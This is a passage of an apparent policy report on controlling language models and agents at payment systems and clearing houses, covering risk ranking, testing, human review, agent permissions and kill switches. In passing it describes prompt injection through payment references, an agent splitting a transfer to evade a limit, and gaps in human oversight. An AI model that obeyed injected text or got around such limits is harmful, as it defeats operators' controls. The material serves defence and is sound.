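The inventory needs more detail for agents. Some banks also record which tools each agent can access and what restricts it, according to the FSB. Where several departments reuse the same agent, a few banks approve it once for a defined set of tasks and record those limits in the inventory. This saves work, but an agent that is safe when it searches logs may not be safe when another department lets it change settings, so a new permission should count as a new use.

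For generative models, the FSB also suggests keeping earlier versions of prompts so that the operator can return to one that worked. It recommends logging the model's written reasoning to help explain its outputs. The log can help an investigator find where an answer went wrong, but it does not prove that the answer was sound.

Finding the uses of language models is the hard part. Asking department heads will turn up the projects they know about and are proud of, but it will miss two other kinds of use.

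**Features inside bought software.** The supplier of a help-desk system may add a button that summarises members' complaints, as part of a routine update that nobody at the operator reviews. The model behind the button belongs to an *nth party*, a supplier further down the chain with whom the operator has no contract. To find such features, the operator can ask each of its software suppliers whether the product contains a language model, whose model it is, what data the model receives and whether the operator can turn it off. The answers go out of date, so the operator should repeat the questions at each contract renewal and major update.

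An analyst who is short of time might paste a member's confidential accounts into a public chatbot without approval. The operator can check network logs for staff who connect to AI services from its computers, and expense claims for subscriptions, but neither check will detect someone using a personal phone.

The FSB notes that some institutions deal with this by limiting staff to named tools on approved platforms. This works better if the approved tool is good. If it is much worse than what staff have at home, many will be tempted to keep using their own tools in secret. It also helps to give staff a month to report, without being punished, what they have been using. The operator would be forgiving some rule breaches, but it would learn which tasks staff most want help with and where its data may have gone.

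### Four tests for ranking a use

An operator cannot examine every use with equal care. The FSB recommends simpler procedures for uses of low importance and risk, and rigorous ones where both are high, but leaves institutions to devise their own scale for ranking uses. An operator could base its scale on four tests that reflect the distinctive features of infrastructures.

| Test | Low | Medium | High |
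|---|---|---|---|
| **Service:** what could the model affect? | Internal work only | A critical service uses the output but does not wait for it | A critical service waits for the output, or the model can alter that service |
| **Speed:** how fast would harm spread? | The operator would have days to correct the error | A few participants would suffer the same day | Many participants would suffer the same day |
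| **Reversal:** can the operator undo the harm? | Yes, at little cost | Yes, but at significant cost | No, or participants would bear losses they could not recover |
| **Replacement:** how soon could staff or another model take over in full? | The same day | Within a week | Later than that |

Here, a service is critical if its interruption would stop the infrastructure from clearing, settling or paying. The service test should cover everything the model can access, not just its intended task. The FSB similarly warns that an agent with an unimportant job can still do serious harm if it can reach sensitive data or important systems.

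A use's rank is its highest score on service, speed or reversal. A high score on replacement also makes the rank high if a critical service uses the output. Otherwise replacement does not count, because a tool may be impossible to replace and still be unimportant, such as one for planning staff holidays.

Averaging the scores would let a low risk in one area hide a high risk in another. Suppose a use scores high on service and reversal, medium on speed and low on replacement. With one point for low, two for medium and three for high, the average is 2.25, which rounds to medium. Yet the service stops without the model, and the operator cannot undo the model's mistakes. The model is easy to replace, but replacing it would not recover money already lost.

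The operator should also rank each use before taking account of safeguards. The FSB calls the risk at this stage inherent risk, and the risk that remains once safeguards are in place residual risk. The distinction matters most for human review. If an operator ranks its screening model low because an analyst approves every recommendation, it will have little reason to check whether the analysts are reading the alerts. The operator should use the inherent risk to decide how closely to examine a use, and the residual risk to decide whether the use goes ahead.

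One reasonable objection is that too many uses will rank high. A risk team of four cannot fully examine 40 uses and may end up reviewing each one superficially. In that case, the operator should slow its adoption of AI or hire more reviewers rather than relax the scale, because relaxing it would reduce the team's workload but not the risk.

Business owners will want a low rank because it means less work, so the owner should propose a rank and the risk function should decide it, recording its reasons for auditors to read later. Careful people will still sometimes disagree about whether harm would reach "a few" participants or "many". When they do, the higher rank is safer until the institution has some experience with the use.

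### Three uses, ranked

| Use | Service | Speed | Reversal | Replacement | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting routine notices to members | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Closing sanctions and fraud alerts | High | Medium | High | Depends on staffing | High |
| Agent that changes margin-calculation code | High | High | High | Low | High |

**Drafting notices to members.** A clearing house uses a model to draft notices about matters such as next month's holiday hours. If the model gets a date wrong and the reviewer misses it, every member receives the error, but the clearing house has weeks to send a correction. Staff could easily write the notices themselves.

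A notice that tells members to pay a certain sum by 10am, perhaps because another member has defaulted, would rank higher. Members might move large amounts of cash before a correction reached them, so this use scores high on speed. The clearing house should either record urgent notices as a separate, high-ranked use or have staff write them from a fixed template. The template is probably better, since such notices are rare and the model would save little time.

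At the payment system operator with 5,000 sanctions and fraud alerts a day, payments wait until someone resolves the alerts. If the model wrongly recommends closing an alert and the analyst agrees, the payment goes through. A fraudster may then move the money before anyone asks for it back, and any breach of sanctions law has already happened. The speed score is medium because each mistake usually harms one or two participants, although a model that repeats a mistake all day could harm many more.

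The opposite mistake is sending too many harmless alerts to investigators. This delays payments and annoys participants, but the operator can release the payments once it notices. The operator should count the two kinds of mistake separately, because a model can easily reduce one by making more of the other.

Sanctions alerts and fraud alerts should also have separate entries in the inventory, even if the same model handles both. Sanctions lists are published, so the operator can test the model against known names. Fraudsters change their methods to get past controls, so a model that performed well in spring may miss a new kind of fraud in autumn. The FSB accepts that a hard-to-explain model may be justified for some fraud detection if it predicts better. That argument is weaker for sanctions, because the operator may have to explain to the authorities why it released a particular payment.

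Suppose a clearing house holds £20 billion of initial margin, and an agent rewrites part of the margin-calculation code to make it run faster. The new version gives members too little credit for positions that offset one another, which raises requirements by 5%. At the next calculation, members together owe another £1 billion, which they may have to find within hours. Engineers can restore the old code in minutes, but they cannot undo the asset sales that members made to raise the cash.

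The reverse error may be worse. If the new code sets margin 5% too low, the clearing house has £1 billion less protection than it intended, and members have much less reason to complain. The clearing house might discover the shortfall only when a member defaults and that member's margin does not cover the loss.

The agent is easy to replace because engineers can write the code themselves, though more slowly. That helps if the agent is unavailable, but it doesn't fix a faulty change that has already gone live. Even if this use ranks high for potential harm, the clearing house could still allow it by letting the agent propose changes on a separate copy of the code but not alter the live version. A later section describes such limits.

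### How a low-ranked use becomes critical

The FSB observes that institutions often introduce AI in less important work and extend it to critical operations as they become comfortable with it. It therefore recommends reassessing each use at regular intervals and when certain events occur, such as a decision to use the AI in a critical operation. But staff can come to depend on a model without anyone making such a decision.

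Suppose the payment system operator starts in January with a model that only writes a short summary at the top of each alert. Analysts still read the whole alert, which takes four minutes, and decide for themselves. With 5,000 alerts a day and seven working hours per analyst, the operator needs about 48 analysts. It reasonably ranks the summaries low because losing them would be a minor inconvenience.

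By April the analysts have learned that the summaries are usually right, and most read little else. The supplier has added a suggested decision beneath each summary. Each alert now takes one minute, so 12 analysts could do the work. The operator welcomes the saving and does not replace analysts who leave. By December it has 15 analysts, and the inventory still ranks the use low.

Then the model becomes unavailable for a day. Fifteen analysts reading at the old speed can handle 1,575 alerts, so more than 3,400 remain unresolved that evening, with the related payments still on hold. The result may be worse, because analysts who have relied on the summaries for months may read full alerts more slowly and less carefully than before. DIGIT notes that the FSB's final report lists this loss of skill among the risks of AI.

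At no point did anyone propose to make a critical service depend on a language model. The supplier's new feature should have prompted a review, but the change in the analysts' reading habits and the departures would not have appeared in any project plan. The operator needs to track measures that reveal dependence:

- How long does an analyst spend on each alert? A fall from four minutes to one means that the model is now doing most of the reading.
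- How often do analysts reject the recommendation? If rejections almost disappear, the model may have become very good, or the analysts may have stopped checking. The figure alone cannot show which, so someone has to examine a sample of alerts independently.
- How many alerts could the present staff resolve in a day without the model? This is the "without it" field in the inventory.

The last measure gives the clearest trigger for a new ranking, which the operator could require as soon as its staff can no longer resolve a normal day's alerts on their own. In the example, that would have happened when the 48th analyst left and nobody filled the post, many months before the model failed. The operator might still have let the team shrink, but its executives would have had to approve the dependence on the model and pay for a fallback.

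It should base the figure on a trial rather than an estimate. One morning a quarter, some analysts could work with the model switched off while a supervisor counts the alerts they resolve and checks their decisions. They would work more slowly for those few hours, but they would stay in practice at reading alerts in full.

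## Testing a language model before and after it goes live

An operator that ranks a use as high needs evidence that the model does the work well enough, and new evidence whenever the model or the work changes. Clearing houses have long gathered such evidence about the models they use to set margin, and some of their methods also suit language models.

### How a clearing house tests its margin model

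Under the PFMI, the initial margin that a clearing house's model sets must cover at least 99% of the estimated distribution of losses from replacing a defaulter's positions. The clearing house checks this with daily backtests, which compare the margin it required with the loss that actual price moves would have caused. If the model meets the standard, the margin on a given portfolio should fall short about five times in 500 trading days, and is very unlikely to fall short fifteen times.

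Stress models estimate losses in extreme shocks, but too few such shocks have occurred to backtest the models properly, so reviewers question the choice of scenarios instead. They also work backwards, asking how severe a shock would have to be to exhaust the default fund and whether such a shock is plausible.

Someone independent of the developers validates the models, normally at least once a year. In the EU, a clearing house also needs its regulators' approval before significantly changing them.

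Independent review and approval of changes carry over to a language model fairly easily, but backtesting does not. A clearing house can see from the market within days, at no cost, whether margin was sufficient. When a payment system operator wrongly closes a sanctions alert, the payment settles and the mistake may surface years later or never. The operator therefore has to pay experienced people to read alerts and establish the right answers.

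### What the guidance on model risk covers

SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve issued to banks in 2011, was the main American text on testing models until 17 April 2026, when the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other bank regulators, replaced it. The new guidance also replaced a 2021 statement on models that help banks comply with anti-money-laundering law.

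A footnote in the SR 26-2 guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI, such as a fraud detector that learned from past transactions, but not a language model that reads the detector's alerts. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks must still control the excluded tools under regulators' general expectations on risk management. The regulators plan to ask for public comment on generative and agentic AI. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

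The UK equivalent, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), has no such exclusion. Slides from the PRA's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025) describe the principles as supporting risk management "for all model types". The principles apply only to banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models. Lagan's *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23* reports that the PRA extended them to those banks' stress-testing models in April 2026.

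Neither text was written for operators, and even the banks are still working out how to apply such principles to AI. Senior heads of model risk who met in October 2025 acknowledged gaps in their inventories, monitoring and validation, according to a summary by the consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025).

Operators can still borrow from both. The most useful idea in the American text is "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with enough expertise, independence and standing to force a change. The Federal Reserve also expects banks to validate models they buy, even if the vendor withholds the code and data. Language model vendors usually withhold both, so operators have to rely mainly on testing the model's output.

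### Defining the errors and building the test set

The payment system operator with 5,000 alerts a day should first write down exactly what the model does. The model reads an alert, the payment message and the entry on the sanctions list, then recommends closing the alert or investigating it. Closing an alert that deserves an investigation is a more serious error than sending a harmless alert to an investigator.

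The operator should set a limit for each type of error before it sees any results. It might accept a model that misses under 1% of the alerts that deserve investigation, examine the causes if the model misses between 1% and 3%, and reject it if it misses more. It might also limit the model to sending investigators 500 alerts a day. The FSB prefers thresholds set in advance, although it acknowledges in its draft that this is harder for agents, because the steps an agent takes matter as well as the result.

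The test cases should come mainly from the operator's own past alerts, because published tests usually measure something narrower. In a paper for the Federal Reserve Board, *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025) assessed language models on fuzzy matching, the comparison of names that are similar but not identical. To resolve an alert, an analyst may also weigh a date of birth, an address and the purpose of the payment, so a model's score on names does not give its error rate on alerts. Another advantage of using the operator's private alerts is that the model is unlikely to have seen them in training.

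Past decisions are not always correct, however. Two experienced investigators should re-read each test case separately, without seeing the original decision, and a third should settle any disagreement. If about ten alerts a day deserve investigation, a year of 250 working days provides 2,500 of them. It would be a mistake to use only typical ones, so the set should also include:

- rare cases, such as a name transliterated from an unfamiliar alphabet, or a company that a sanctioned person owns but that appears on no list
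- adversarial cases, such as a name split across two fields, or a payment reference stating that compliance staff have already cleared the payment, which a language model may treat as an instruction
- reworded cases, because small changes in wording can significantly change a language model's output, as the FSB warns
- cases with too little evidence to decide, where the right answer is to investigate.

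Testing a model on alerts with too little evidence shows whether it guesses when it should refer them to an investigator. An operator comparing two models should look at how many alerts each one wrongly closes and how many it refers, as well as how often it guesses. Suppose one model cannot resolve 10 alerts in 100 and wrongly closes 60% of those, while another cannot resolve 50 in 100 and wrongly closes 12% of those. Both wrongly close six alerts, but the first refers four to investigators and the second refers 44.

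The operator should keep part of the test set away from the people who write the model's instructions. They will adjust the wording until the model does well on the cases they can see, and the operator can only tell whether it has improved more generally by testing it on cases they haven't seen.

### How many clean cases are enough?

Suppose the model would close 4,500 of the 5,000 daily alerts. Investigators re-read 300 of these closures, picked at random, and find no mistakes. If the true error rate is *p* and errors are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. In general, if *n* randomly chosen cases contain no mistakes, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*.

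An error rate of 1% would allow 45 wrong closures a day, but only ten alerts a day deserve investigation, so the operator has learned almost nothing from the test. A program that closed every alert without reading it would be wrong only 0.2% of the time and would have a 55% chance of passing the same test.

Lowering the bound to 0.01% takes about 30,000 cases with no mistakes. At four minutes each, that is 2,000 hours of reading, or 286 working days for one analyst. If the investigators found a single mistake, they would need about 47,000 cases in total to reach the same bound.

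It is much cheaper to test the model on alerts that are known to deserve investigation:

| Test in which no errors appear | 95% upper bound | Wrong closures the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 300 random closures | 1% of closures | 45 a day |
| 30,000 random closures | 0.01% of closures | 9 in a month of 20 working days |
| 300 alerts that deserve investigation | 1% of such alerts | 2 in a month of 20 working days |

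The last test is limited because past alerts of this kind are mostly ones that analysts caught. The model may also misjudge the alerts that analysts missed, which remain among the closed cases. The operator should therefore still re-read a random sample of closed cases, including a larger share of those from members or countries where it suspects its staff have missed problems.

All these figures assume that errors are independent, but language models often repeat a mistake on similar cases. If alerts come in groups of *m* similar cases, a rough correction is to divide the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *r* is the correlation between errors within a group, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical results. With groups of 20 and an *r* of 0.5, the divisor is 10.5, so the 30,000 cases count as only about 2,900 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.01% to about 0.1%. Adding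 new names and kinds of payment to the test helps more than adding near-copies of the same alert.

### Comparing the model with staff

A miss rate of 1% means little until the operator knows how often its analysts miss the same alerts. The operator should have some analysts work through the test set under normal time pressure, without telling them it is a test. If they miss 3%, a model that misses 1% may be an improvement, but the operator should check whether the alerts the model misses share a feature that a criminal could exploit.

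A firm has to be willing to stop the project if the new model does not do better in the comparison. In one of the FSB's case studies, a large international bank expected a new machine learning model to beat the older method in its trading business. Tests showed that the new model was not consistently better, and that its training data did not represent the data it would process in use. The bank postponed the new model and kept the older method.

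If the model does well on past cases, the next step is a parallel run. For 20 working days the model processes every live alert, but analysts make their decisions without seeing its recommendations. This produces 100,000 comparisons, including about 200 alerts that deserve investigation. Senior investigators read every alert that an analyst escalated and the model would have closed, plus a sample of those that the analyst closed and the model would have closed too. The run also tests how well the model performs during the afternoon rush and whether the vendor's service slows down, neither of which can be tested on past cases.

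Analysts must not see the model's recommendations during the run. If they do, they may start to defer to the model, and the operator will mistake their agreement for evidence that the model is accurate.

### An experiment with liquidity in a payment system

Aldasoro and Desai (2025), in *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, tested OpenAI's o3 model as the cash manager of a bank that sends payments through a high-value system similar to CHAPS. A cash manager has to keep enough money at the central bank to avoid delaying payments, but holding more is expensive.

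The researchers used the ordinary ChatGPT website with default settings, gave the model no special training, and ran each of three invented scenarios ten times in separate sessions.

| Scenario | Usual answer | Runs with that answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bank has $10 and two $1 payments waiting. An urgent $10 payment may come next period. | Delay both payments | 10 of 10 |
| The bank has $10, with payments of $1 and $2 waiting. It has a 90% chance of receiving $2 now and a 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment next period. | Send $1 and hold $2 | 9 of 10 |
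| The bank must choose how much money to set aside at a cost of 1.5%, given likely receipts, a probable urgent payment and penalties for delay. | Set aside $5 | 8 of 10 |

The model's first answer did not change when Aldasoro and Desai replaced "urgent" with words such as "important", or raised the amounts to billions of dollars. When they varied the probability of the urgent payment, the model delayed the small payments in all ten runs at every probability from 50% down to 0.5%, and in seven of ten runs at 0.1%.

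They conclude that the model "closely replicates key prudential cash-management practices". That seems too strong. By the same calculation as for the screening alerts, ten identical answers out of ten are compatible with a different answer in about a quarter of all runs. More importantly, a model can be consistent without being right. A bank that follows the model's advice holds back two payments to prepare for an event that has a 0.5% chance of happening. The prompt gave no cost for delay, so we can't tell whether this is prudent or wasteful. If many banks did this, payments could stall across the system.

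In the second scenario, the model recommended sending $1 in nine runs out of ten, which was probably the wrong choice. If the expected $2 arrives, the bank can fund the urgent $10 payment whether it has sent $1 or $2. If the money does not arrive, the bank cannot fund the payment in either case. Sending $2 therefore settles more at the same risk of falling short. Aldasoro and Desai also call the model's decision "not fully optimal".

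They also had an agent, running on the newer GPT-5, fill in an online multiple-choice form. Some questions described suspicious instructions, such as several $50 million transfers from a client who usually sends $1 million to $5 million. The agent tended to ask for human help with these, which is encouraging, but the paper does not report an error rate.

The experiment shows that a general-purpose model could give plausible advice on simple liquidity problems in 2025, but not that a model could manage a bank's liquidity, let alone an operator's system. The scenarios had at most a few payments, no real money moved, and no human cash managers answered the same questions. The experiment also didn't have several agents interacting, as they would if many banks used them. Aldasoro and Desai call for tests of such interactions and for real-world pilots. In the abstract of the later journal version,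 they ask only whether models can "assist with" these tasks.

### Why a model's explanation is weak evidence

The third scenario also shows why an operator should not rely on a model's stated reasons. The bank starts with $5, pays it out, and then needs two incoming $5 payments to fund the urgent $10 payment. Each incoming payment has a 99% chance of arriving, so at least one fails about 2% of the time. Since the urgent payment has a 90% chance of occurring, the bank would run short in about 1.8% of cases.

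The summary of the model's reasoning printed by Aldasoro and Desai covers only the case where both incoming payments fail, which gives a 0.045% chance of having to borrow. But one failure is enough to require borrowing, so the correct figure is 1.8%, about 40 times as high. Setting aside $5 is still sensible, since a 1.8% risk hardly justifies paying for another $5 every day. However, a reviewer who accepted the explanation because the answer looked right would have approved a serious mistake in the risk calculation.

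A model's explanation is also generated text, so even one without errors may not describe how the model reached its answer. The operator can test an explanation by changing the fact it cites. Suppose the model recommends closing an alert and says the reason is that the customer's date of birth differs from the one on the sanctions list. The operator changes the date to match and runs the alert again. If the model still recommends closing the alert and gives a new reason, the date probably did not determine the first answer. If the recommendation changes, the date mattered, though other facts may have mattered too. Repeating this test on a few hundred alerts would show how far investigators can trust the explanations.

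Explanations still help investigators find relevant passages quickly, and an investigator can check that a quoted date appears in the payment message. But an auditor who asks why the operator trusts the model should receive test results rather than well-written explanations.

### Fixing the version and testing every change

Test results apply only to the system the operator tested, so the operator should record the exact model version, the instructions, the settings and the software that supplies the data, and keep them unchanged. A change to any of these, even one new sentence in the instructions, can alter the output.

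When the vendor releases a new version, the operator should run the old and new versions on the same cases and read every case where they disagree. This is more informative than comparing their average scores, which can stay the same even if the new version fixes ten old mistakes and introduces ten new ones. The independent risk function should then approve or reject the change, as it would for a change to a margin model.

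The choice of test cases matters more than their number. After the June update, the screening model missed 20% of the alerts that deserved investigation, up from 1%. A retest on 50 random past alerts would probably not include any of these. A retest on 5,000 would include about ten, and the updated model would still catch all ten about one time in nine. On 100 alerts chosen because they deserve investigation, the old model would miss about one and the updated model about 20.

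Smaller declines are harder to detect. If the miss rate rose from 1% to 2%, a test on 300 such alerts would show about six misses instead of three, which could easily be chance.

The operator may not have time to finish testing the new version before the vendor withdraws the old one, so the contract should require enough notice to prevent this. For the models its guidance covers, the Federal Reserve accepts that a bank may have to use one before validation is complete, and suggests limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. An operator could similarly limit the new version to the simplest alerts for the first few weeks.

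### Watching for drift

A language model's performance can drift even if its version stays the same, because the work changes. Governments add names to sanctions lists, fraudsters try new methods, and a new member may send payments in a format the model has rarely processed.

An operator can detect a rise in the miss rate by inserting test alerts with known answers into the daily queue. Suppose it inserts five a day that deserve investigation, or 25 a week, and raises an alarm if the model misses two or more in a week. At the original miss rate of 1%, this would cause a false alarm about once every nine months. At the June rate of 20%, it would have had a 97% chance of catching the problem within the first week. The operator must ensure that the test payments cannot reach settlement, and should vary them so that they resemble current cases.

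If the vendor does not let the operator stay on one version of the model, the operator can run 100 standard cases every morning before the system opens. A sudden change in the results would suggest that the vendor changed something overnight.

Simple counts can also give early warning. If a model that handles 5,000 alerts a day normally recommends closing 90% of them and the figure rises to 95% in a week, 250 fewer alerts a day are reaching investigators. There may be a good reason, such as a correction to a list that had been causing false matches, but someone should find out before the analysts get used to the lighter workload.

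The test set also goes out of date, so the operator should add newly confirmed cases every few months, while keeping a fixed core of old ones to compare results from year to year. When an alarm about the model's performance turns out to be real, the operator should re-read the alerts that the model has closed since its last good test result, because some of those payments may need to be reported to the authorities.

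## Deciding what the model may do without a person

An operator that knows its model's error rate still has to decide whether a person must approve each answer before it takes effect. The right decision can differ between two uses of the same model, and even between two answers to the same question.

### Four grades of autonomy

At the lowest grade of autonomy, the model writes a draft and a person finishes it. At the second, the model recommends a specific action and a person decides whether to take it. At the third, the action takes effect after a set delay unless a person vetoes it. At the highest grade, the model acts alone, and staff learn of the action afterwards, if at all.

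| Grade | Compliance | Risk management | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | Summary of a case for an investigator | Summary of a member's accounts | Report on an outage |
| Recommend | Closing a sanctions alert | Asking a member for more collateral | Changing a setting on a live system |
| Act unless vetoed | Asking a bank for a missing date of birth | Asking a member why a report is late | Restarting a server that produces internal reports |
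| Act alone | Sending an alert to an investigator | Adding a news story to a member's file | Searching logs and opening a fault report |

Screening appears at two grades because the operator can release a payment it wrongly held but cannot recall one it wrongly released. The operator can therefore let the model escalate alerts without approval, up to a daily limit, while a person approves every decision to close one.

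A veto only helps if the person holding it has time to assess each action. If an agent proposes 30 actions an hour and the employee watching needs four minutes to assess each one, that employee can assess 15, and the other 15 take effect unread. The operator would still record every action as subject to veto, although the agent was taking half of them without review.

The FSB's draft uses different names. "Human-in-the-loop" means that a person approves every decision, which the FSB thinks may suit work where accuracy matters more than speed. "Human-on-the-loop" means that people step in periodically or when something looks wrong, and "human-in-command" means that they set an agent's overall limits. The FSB also suggests defining triggers for moving from one form to another. For example, an operator could decide in advance that analysts will go back to reading every alert in full if the model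 fails its weekly test.

### Why settlement has to be predictable

*How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note published by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), describes a conflict between deterministic payment infrastructures and probabilistic language models. Payment infrastructures apply preset rules, so the same instruction in the same circumstances always has the same result, whereas a language model may respond differently to identical requests.

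An operator can reduce the variation by lowering the model's "temperature", the setting that controls how random its choice of words is. Davidovic and Tourpe argue that this is not enough, because a more predictable model still does not follow a rule that others can inspect. When a payment system rejects an instruction because the sending bank lacks funds, the bank can check its balance against the rule, but if a language model rejected it, the bank would have only a generated explanation to check.

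Their solution is to separate the work into three layers:

1. An agent interprets what someone wants and turns it into a structured instruction.
2. Fixed rules check whether the instruction is allowed. If it fails, the rules reject it or return it to the agent for revision.
3. The settlement system executes the approved instruction exactly as it stands.

The note is mainly about agents that act for payers, such as a shopping assistant that buys a book when the price is right. But the same separation works inside an operator, where an agent might propose a change to a setting and a conventional program would decide whether to apply it.

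Davidovic and Tourpe present the layers as a design principle, not a description of existing systems, and they do not apply it entirely consistently. They keep agents out of the settlement layer but later suggest that an agent could validate a compliance check there. In a footnote, they accept that limited uses are possible but would somewhat reduce legal certainty. An operator should take the stricter view and keep agents out of settlement, because by then the instruction is complete and there is nothing left to interpret.

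### What fixed rules catch, and what they miss

Suppose a clearing house lets an agent propose changes to the parameters of its margin model. A separate program, with no language model in it, then checks each proposal:

- **Format.** Does the proposal name a real parameter and give a value in the right units?
- **Authority.** May this agent propose this change, and has the right person approved it?
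- **Limits.** How much would the change add to or take off each member's margin?

The limits need to cover the total change over a day as well as each single change. If the clearing house holds £20 billion of initial margin and allows changes of up to 1%, a single change can add at most £200 million, but five such increases in a row would add just over £1 billion. In a market crash, a justified increase might exceed the limit, so the program should refer changes above the limit to a person rather than block them.

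An approval should apply only to the exact change the approver saw. If someone approves an increase of 0.5% and the agent then revises it to 5%, the program should treat the approval as void. Approvals should also expire, since a change that made sense at 9am may do harm by 3pm.

If the program returns rejected proposals to the agent, the agent may get around a £10 million transfer limit by splitting a £25 million transfer into three. The program should add up related transfers and limit the number of attempts.

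Fixed rules are good at catching malformed, oversized and unauthorised instructions, but much worse at catching bad judgement. In screening, one rule could stop the model from closing an alert if the name, date of birth and nationality all match the sanctions list. Another could reject a closure if the model's explanation quotes a date that is not in the payment message, but most wrong closures would pass both checks.

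Davidovic and Tourpe write that AI detection tools may inform the controls in the second layer but do not authorise payments themselves. But if the rule is to release a payment once its alert is closed, a model that closes the alert has in effect authorised the payment.

### How well people catch a model's mistakes

Operators usually rely on human reviewers to catch errors of judgement. The FSB says in its draft that reviewers need the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer, and suggests rewarding reviewers for the quality of their decisions. It also recommends investigating when reviewers approve every recommendation an agent makes.

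Speed makes the problem worse. The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* quotes the FSB's warning that the risks from autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed". Davidovic and Tourpe consider human review insufficient on its own, particularly when failures come in clusters or leave little time to react.

Neither the FSB's advice on human oversight nor the IMF note includes an estimate of the share of a model's mistakes that reviewers catch. That share probably varies with the task, the workload and how often the model is wrong, so an operator needs its own estimate.

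The operator can estimate how often analysts catch the model's mistakes by planting wrong recommendations in their queue, much as it plants test alerts for the model. If analysts catch 35 out of 50, the estimated rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%. With 140 out of 200, the range narrows to between 63% and 76%. The operator should space the planted cases out, because analysts who see a mistake every hour are likely to read more carefully than usual. At one each working day, 200 cases would take about ten months.

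The operator can also test whether the model's recommendations mislead people. It could give two groups of analysts the same difficult alerts and show only one group the model's recommendations, all of them wrong. If the group without recommendations gets 85% of the alerts right and the other group only 70%, the recommendations have made the analysts' decisions worse. One remedy is to have analysts record their own decision before they see the model's. This takes longer, so the operator might reserve it for the alerts where a mistake would do the most harm.

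### What a 10% sample would catch

Suppose the payment system operator with 5,000 alerts a day stops approving closures one by one. The model now closes 4,500 alerts a day by itself, and reviewers re-read a random 10% of them. Then a faulty update causes the model to close nine of the ten alerts a day that deserve an investigation, which is still an error rate of only 0.2% of closures.

| | Per day | Per month of 20 working days |
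|---|---|---|
| Wrong closures | 9 | 180 |
| Wrong closures in the 10% sample | 0.9 | 18 |
| Caught by reviewers who notice 70% | 0.6 | 13 |
| Not caught | 8.4 | 167 |

Reviewers would find no wrong closures on about half of all days. Over a five-day week they would find about three, with only a 4% chance of finding none. When the model was working properly and missing 1% of the alerts that deserved investigation, reviewers would have found a mistake in the same sample about once every seven months, so three in a week is a clear warning. By then, however, the model would have wrongly closed 45 alerts, and about 42 of them would remain undetected.

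Sampling reveals a trend but prevents little harm. If reviewers read the sample after the payments have gone out, they prevent none of the harm from the cases they find. At four minutes an alert, reviewing 450 alerts also takes 30 hours, or more than four working days for one analyst. Re-reading all 4,500 would take about 43 analysts, which would cancel most of the saving from using the model. At a 70% catch rate, they would still miss nearly three wrong closures a day.

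The operator can prevent more harm with the same effort by choosing which closures to review and holding those payments until the review is done. Fixed rules might select closures that involve large payments, first payments to a new recipient or names transliterated from other alphabets. If the 450 selected closures included six of the nine mistakes, reviewers would catch about four a day. The operator would still need a small random sample to find kinds of mistakes that the rules don't cover.

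Planted test alerts, which the operator already uses to watch for drift, would expose this failure much sooner. If the operator plants five alerts a day that deserve investigation, a model that misses 90% of them will almost certainly fail on the first day. An operator that wants to let a model close alerts alone should therefore rely mainly on planted alerts to detect a sudden decline. Until it has shown that they work, it should still require a person to approve the closure of sanctions alerts.

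### Permissions for agents

An agent needs limits on what it can reach as well as on what it may decide. Suppose an operator uses one to find out why settlement has slowed down, as happened at CHAPS in September 2024, and lets it switch off unnecessary logging. Its permissions might look like this:

| Control | Setting for this agent |
|---|---|
| Identity | Its own account, never an engineer's |
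| Reading | Performance logs, but not payment messages |
| Changes | Logging levels on four named servers, at most one change every 15 minutes |
| Approval | The engineer on duty approves any other change |
| Expiry | Access ends when the engineer closes the incident |
| Record | The servers log every command somewhere the agent cannot edit |

These settings follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. The FSB extends the principle to sub-agents, which are agents that another agent launches to do part of its work. No agent should be able to widen its own permissions or give a sub-agent more than it has.

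JPMorgan Chase's response to the FSB argues that firms should be able to distinguish an agent's actions from those of people and traditional software, and treats this as the basis for other preventive controls. The separate account is important because if the agent used an engineer's account, the log would show its actions as the engineer's, and the operator could not cut off the agent without locking out the engineer too.

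The FSB's draft suggests having one or two people approve large transactions, and restricting agents' direct access to payment systems so that a person has to execute each transaction. Davidovic and Tourpe rely more on fixed rules here. An operator should use both, because fixed rules apply the same checks however many transactions there are, while a person can question a transaction that is valid but makes no sense.

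Staff can use logs to detect an agent that is exceeding its task. The FSB recommends recording the tools and data an agent uses at each step, and looking for signs such as queries to databases it does not need. If the agent that investigates slowdowns starts searching members' contact details, someone should find out why, even if it has changed nothing.

### Stopping an agent halfway

Staff must also be able to stop an agent in the middle of a task without leaving a transfer half-finished. Suppose an agent is moving collateral between accounts for each of 300 members, and someone stops it during the 141st transfer. If it has debited the first account but not yet credited the second, that member's collateral is missing from both. The operator should design each transfer to either complete or reverse as a whole, as in delivery versus payment. If the 141st transfer reverses, staff would then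 know that 140 members are done and 160 remain.

The stop has to work from outside the agent, for example by withdrawing its account's access, because a message telling the agent to stop works only if the agent acts on it. The operator should also cancel any instructions the agent has already queued.

Davidovic and Tourpe recommend graduated responses rather than an abrupt shutdown. An operator could offer three: refusing new tasks, pausing after the current step, or cutting off access at once. They also point out that a badly designed switch can become a single point of failure or give an attacker a way to halt the system. The controls therefore need their own security and a record of who used them. The manager on duty should be able to use any of the three without calling a meeting, and staff should rehearse using them while the agent is busy. Staff also need a way to carry on the work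 without the agent, which a later section covers.

### When outside text misleads an agent

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it cannot reliably distinguish the two. An outsider can exploit this by hiding instructions in a document, an attack known as prompt injection. Operators cannot avoid the risk by excluding outside text, because payment messages, members' accounts and news stories all come from outside.

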